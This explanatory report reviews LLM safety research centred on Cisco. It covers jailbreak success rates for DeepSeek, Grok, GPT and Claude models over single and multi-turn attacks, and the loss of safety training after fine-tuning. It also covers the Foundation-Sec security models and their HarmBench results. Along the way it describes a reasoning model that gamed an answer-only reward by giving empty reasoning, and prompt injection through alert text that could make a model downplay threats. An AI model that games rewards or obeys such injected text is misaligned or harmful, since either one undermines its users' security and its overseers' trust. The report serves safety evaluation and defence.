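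Some coverage was more careful. Gizmodo reported Llama's 96% score alongside R1's, and CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* pointed out that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Readers made the same point under Cisco's post.

Stronger evidence of a gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones came in September 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model tested was R1-0528, an updated R1. It complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. AI agents built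 on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Another reason for caution is that the models may have been tested under different conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the testers ran the models from locally stored weights. They can't have done this with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so they must have reached those models through a service that may have had its own filters. Filters could account for part of the gap between 94% and 8%, but probably not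 most of it.

Not every Chinese model with public weights shared DeepSeek's weakness. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from the Beijing company Z.ai refused most malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. But the model refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, apparently because their wording was not openly malicious. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open model can remove its refusals by other means, so prompt tests show only the minimum that a determined person could get from it. DeepSeek had made uneven progress by 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, its V4-Pro model refused every direct harmful request, but attackers with little skill still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

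### Cisco's 2026 test of newer models

In May 2026, Conley and Chang argued that the usual single-prompt tests give a misleading picture of safety. They compared success rates for single prompts with those for attacks that continue over several turns of one conversation. The attack on R1 falls between the two, because it drew on earlier attempts but did not build on the model's replies within one conversation. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

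| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look about equally safe on single prompts, but attacks over several turns succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude. The single-turn and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. Five of those eight did worse over several turns, and the other three, all Amazon Nova models, did better. The claim in SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) that success rates climbed sharply for every model is therefore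 wrong.

The Nova results also raise a question about the method, because extra turns should not make a model safer when an attacker can always stop after the first message. Conley and Chang list different categories for the two tests, so the prompts seem to have differed too, which may partly explain the gap between the two rates. Also, the multi-turn rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and there were almost five per conversation. The share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded could be higher.

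The samples were much larger than in the R1 test, and the margin of error on the single-prompt rates was at most about two percentage points. But Cisco's team had chosen the prompts partly because they were good at breaking models, and Conley and Chang used the existing success labels without rechecking them. They warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often such failures happen in real use. They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add.

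Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish success rates for each kind of attack with every new model, and that buyers look closely at any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. They also want developers to disclose how settings such as reasoning mode affect safety. A company that chose Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, perhaps to save time or money, could not have known from a single published score that it was getting a model about twice as easy to jailbreak over a long conversation.

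## Fine-tuning, lost safety training and the Foundation-Sec models

Cisco's jailbreak tests used models as their developers had released them. Many companies instead take an open model and fine-tune it on material from their own field. In May 2024, Robust Intelligence published a study of three models that had lost much of their safety training after being fine-tuned this way, although the new material was harmless. The following year the same research group, by then at Cisco, released Foundation-Sec-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with extra training on cybersecurity texts. Its later chat and reasoning versions had no dedicated safety training.

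### The May 2024 study

Robust Intelligence (2024) listed the study in a research roundup dated 29 May. The copy on Cisco's blog lists only Blaine Nelson, who later co-wrote all three Foundation-Sec reports with Kassianik, so the study is best treated as the team's work rather than Kassianik's own.

The researchers compared Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model that had resisted their earlier automated attacks, with three versions that Microsoft researchers had fine-tuned for biomedicine, finance and law. The Microsoft project, AdaptLLM, turns raw text, such as research abstracts or financial news, into reading-comprehension exercises and mixes them with general instructions.

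The test prompts came from a public benchmark that combines harmful goals with known jailbreaking techniques. The team removed prompts with no harmful request and those in encodings that Llama-2-7B could not read, which left 250. People then scored every response from 0 to 4 for understanding, compliance and harmfulness. The understanding score matters because a model that misreads a jailbreak can look safe.

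All four models scored about the same on understanding the prompts, with averages between 3.78 and 3.93. The original model averaged 0.54 for compliance, while the fine-tuned models averaged between 1.66 and 1.73. Harmfulness scores were above 1 for 1.6% of the original model's responses and for between 26.4% and 27.6% of the fine-tuned models' responses.

Cisco's post opens with the claim that the fine-tuned models were "over 22 times more likely to produce a harmful response", but later describes the same result correctly as 22 times greater odds. The original model gave 4 harmful responses out of 250 (1.6%), and the best of the fine-tuned models gave 66 out of 250 (26.4%). The odds rose 22-fold, from 4 to 246 to 66 to 184, but the rate of harmful responses rose 16.5-fold, which is what most readers would take "times more likely" to mean. Both ratios are imprecise because the original model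 gave only four harmful responses. A rough 95% interval for the 16.5 runs from 6 to 45, though the increase itself is far too large to be chance.

The post also says the fine-tuned models were "more than 3 times more susceptible" to jailbreak instructions. That number is a ratio of average compliance scores, so it does not mean three times as many jailbreaks worked.

It is less clear exactly which models the team compared. Meta released Llama-2-7B both as a base model, which only continues text, and as a chat model with safety training. AdaptLLM says it built its chat models from the chat version and its older base models from the first generation of Llama. Nelson writes that the team tested AdaptLLM's chat models but then quotes a description of how the older ones were made. If the team had used the older models by mistake, the study would show nothing about lost safety training, because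 those models never had any. More likely, both the control and the variants were chat models. The team had used Llama-2-Chat in its earlier attack paper, and a base model would be very unlikely to give harmful answers to only 1.6% of these prompts.

### Why fine-tuning weakens refusals

Nelson hypothesizes that safety training leaves harmful content in the model and only steers the model away from it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which Nelson compares to walking along one of many possible paths. In this account, safety training makes the paths to harmful answers less likely but does not close them. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to favor paths that suit the new material, and does nothing to protect the earlier adjustments. The post includes no experiment to test this hypothesis.

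The study's results fit the idea that harmful content remains in a model after safety training. Research abstracts and stock-market news are unlikely to have taught the models to write toxic or illegal material, so they had probably learned it earlier. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had already found that harmless, widely used datasets can weaken safety training, though less than malicious ones do.

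Kassianik later co-wrote a paper with some bearing on the question, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. In it, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Across 11 models and six scientific topics, they found that hidden states for different subjects fall into separate regions, which a flat boundary can divide. The separation was clearer in later layers. It also grew when a prompt called for step-by-step reasoning or safe behavior, even if the subject stayed the same.

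The team then trained a small neural network as a guardrail that reads the hidden states from the model's final layer. The guardrail substantially raised refusal rates on malicious requests and prompt injections that had got past both the model's safety training and external text filters. The models must therefore have processed many of these requests differently from harmless ones, even when they answered them. This is compatible with Nelson's view that a model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refuses the harmful ones, although the result concerns attacks and not fine-tuning.

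Nelson's post recommends a separate safety layer that fine-tuning cannot affect. But fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, so a company that fine-tunes would at least have to retest a guardrail that reads them, and perhaps retrain it. A filter that reads only text avoids this problem.

Nelson's account is weaker on when the damage occurs. Later studies found that the choice of training data matters a lot, which would not be so if any change to the weights could disturb refusals equally. *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning for code generation and translation weakened safety training the most. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) traced the damage to close similarity between the safety-training data and the fine-tuning data, which made the finished model easier to jailbreak. Using less similar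 data lowered the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%, but most of the problem remained.

The loss is also partly preventable. Jan and colleagues built a safety dataset covering several kinds of task, and it reduced attack success rates without making the models less helpful overall. The AdaptLLM researchers were trying to improve performance in three fields, and Nelson's post mentions no refusal examples in their training mix. The study is therefore good evidence about fine-tuning that ignores safety, but weaker evidence about what a careful developer could achieve.

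*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that seemingly trivial changes to a fine-tuning setup can noticeably alter the results of a safety test. The three AdaptLLM models had closely similar results, so one odd training run is unlikely to explain the May 2024 result. But the same developers made all three using the same method, so the size of the effect may be different in other models.

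### Building Foundation-Sec-8B

Kassianik and colleagues built Foundation-Sec-8B, released in April 2025, from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests, so it had no safety training to lose. They continued its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text.

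The main difficulty was finding enough text. Earlier open security models had typically trained on fewer than 2 billion tokens, while specialized models in other fields often use tens or hundreds of billions. Existing web collections were a poor fit because their quality filters remove much security writing. FineWeb, for example, keeps only pages that a classifier labels as English with high confidence, and descriptions of software vulnerabilities often fail that check because they are full of code and abbreviations.

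The team therefore built its own web crawler and custom tools for sites it already knew were good. The crawler followed links only from pages that passed a relevance filter. The first filter looked for any of about 800 security terms but let through too many irrelevant pages. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite label 26,000 documents as relevant or not, and used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier scored 0.924 on F1, which combines the share of relevant pages a filter catches with the share of pages it lets through that are relevant (1 is perfect).

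The crawl collected more than 4 TiB of raw data, of which just under 25 GiB, or about 0.6%, remained as clean text. Much of the reduction came from stripping web pages down to their text. The team also removed duplicate paragraphs and personal information, and repeated high-quality material on attackers' methods to give it more weight. The result was 5.1 billion tokens, 1% of which the team set aside for testing. Yang, Li and colleagues' later *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 8 billion for the same model, and a later presentation by Cisco (2026) gives 7 billion. Neither explains the difference.

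The table shows average accuracy over ten runs. In the vulnerability test, a model has to match the description of a software flaw to one of the standard categories of weakness. MMLU is a general-knowledge test, included to check whether the model had forgotten other subjects.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability classification | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
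| Threat intelligence questions | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| CyberMetric (security knowledge) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% | 88.9% |
| SecBench (security knowledge) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.7% | 59.3% | not reported | not reported |

The nine-point gain on vulnerability classification is large, and it put an 8-billion-parameter model level with one almost nine times its size. But the new model did not improve on either test of broad security knowledge. Its MMLU score fell by 2.4 points, well beyond the variation between runs, although Kassianik and colleagues conclude that they achieved their gains "without compromising general-purpose functionality". They describe a drop of this size as normal for continued pretraining.

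The model might have memorized some answers to the vulnerability test, because its training text included public vulnerability records and the test uses records of the same kind. Yang and colleagues later built a similar test from more recent entries, on which a reasoning version of Foundation-Sec scored 70.4% and Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.3%. Some of these entries may still predate the end of the model's training data, but memorization is unlikely to explain a lead that large.

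### Strict guardrails and defensive work

The team had a reason to build a model instead of relying on a commercial one. Kassianik and colleagues list restrictive safety guardrails among the barriers that keep security staff from using the leading models. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same complaint. The 2025 base-model report adds that serious attackers can afford to train private models for malicious purposes, and the team hopes an open model will help to "level the playing field" for defenders.

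The complaint is plausible because attackers and defenders often need the same information. An analyst who wants to know how a piece of malware spreads may ask the same question as someone who wants to spread it. The model card for *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, from Foundation AI, the Cisco group that makes the models, shows how similar permitted and prohibited uses can be. It lists attack plans for red teams, who test an organization's defenses by attacking them, as an intended use, but rules out malware, phishing messages and attack plans against specific organizations. It also states that the model cannot verify who its users are or what they intend.

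Neither report measures how often commercial models refuse legitimate security requests, so the size of the problem remains unknown. The argument about attackers is also incomplete, because a well-funded group may gain little from another open model, but people who could never train their own could gain more. The makers of WhiteRabbitNeo, later renamed DeepHat, had responded more radically to the complaint about refusals by deliberately leaving their security models uncensored. Cisco's team chose a middle course, with a chat model that refuses many harmful requests but whose weights anyone can download and change.

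### Safety tests of the chat and reasoning models

The chat model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, came out in August 2025. Weerawardhena and colleagues trained it on example conversations and then on preferences between answers. They avoided teaching it new security facts at this stage because earlier research suggested that doing so makes a model more likely to invent things. They state that it had no dedicated safety training beyond this basic instruction-tuning, and no training against jailbreaks or prompt injection.

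Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning followed in January 2026. Yang and colleagues first trained it on about two million examples written with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of them about safety. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to security, math and instruction-following tasks. Because the reward depended only on the answer, the model at first produced correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning. The researchers fixed this by penalizing reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The finished model scored 75.3% on vulnerability classification, ahead of every other model in the comparison, including GPT-5 at 72.8%. It scored 41.1% on a test of multi-step security reasoning, down from 44.0% before the reinforcement learning.

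Both teams tested safety with the 400 requests in HarmBench. The table shows the share that each setup refused or otherwise handled safely.

| Setup | August 2025 test | January 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta) | 72.43% | 62.75% |
| Foundation-Sec Instruct | 91.98% | 95.00% |
| Foundation-Sec Instruct with Llama Guard | 99.25% | not reported |
| Foundation-Sec Reasoning, no system prompt | not reported | 54.25% |
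| Foundation-Sec Reasoning with system prompt | not reported | 93.00% |
| Foundation-Sec Reasoning with system prompt and Llama Guard | not reported | 98.25% |

The exact figures for the first set of Instruct results come from the model card; the reports round them to 92% and 99%. Llama's score fell by almost ten points between the two tests, more than chance would explain. The procedure must therefore have changed in some way, so small differences between models in this table mean little.

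The effect of the system prompt is much larger. The Reasoning model complied with 183 of the 400 requests without it and 28 with it, and adding Llama Guard reduced that to 7. So 155 of the 372 requests that the model handled safely with the prompt depended on written instructions, which anyone who runs the model can delete. Without them, it did worse than Meta's Llama, which had Meta's own safety training. The Instruct model's 95% was also measured with its default system prompt, and neither report gives a score without one. Weerawardhena and colleagues note that users can modify or override the default prompt.

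These were plain requests with no jailbreak attempt, so Yang and colleagues overstate the 98.25% result when they call it "near-complete protection against adversarial prompts". In the DeepSeek test, where the attacker could keep revising its prompts, Llama 3.1 405B complied with 48 of 50 HarmBench requests. Llama Guard does not guarantee protection either, since TAP got past an earlier version in 2023. Several people who developed these attacks also worked on Foundation-Sec, but the safety sections of the two reports include no results for an adaptive attack on either model.

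The tests also don't show whether the models solve the problem the team complained about. A model can score well on HarmBench by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, including questions a security analyst needs to ask. To find out, the researchers would have needed to add legitimate security requests and count how many the model, its system prompt and Llama Guard blocked.

### Use in Cisco's products

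In February 2026, Cisco announced that a custom version of the Instruct model would write alert summaries in Splunk Enterprise Security, its software for monitoring threats. Each summary gives an overview of the incident, a timeline, the attack techniques involved and recommended next steps. The new model replaced Llama 3.1 70B for this task. In the announcement, Cisco thanks Kassianik among the contributors and promises faster and more consistent summaries, but gives no figures.

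Other Cisco teams also use the models. Security staff at the company's 2026 conference in Amsterdam used the Reasoning model to summarize incidents and answer follow-up questions, as Jarzynka (2026) describes in *Enhancing Security Operations with Cisco Foundation AI Reasoning*. Cisco Identity Intelligence, which looks for suspicious logins, is the company's first product to run entirely on an in-house model, according to Techzine's *Cisco Foundation AI takes on key role within Identity Intelligence*.

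The Splunk version is the kind of fine-tuned model that Nelson's study warned about. Cisco says it checks the model for safety but publishes no results, and it keeps the training details "intentionally opaque". HarmBench would be of limited use here anyway, because an analyst who wants an alert summarized is not asking for anything harmful. Prompt injection is a more relevant danger, because alerts can include text that an attacker wrote, such as an email subject line or a file name. A hidden instruction in that text could lead the model to leave something out of the summary or play down the threat.
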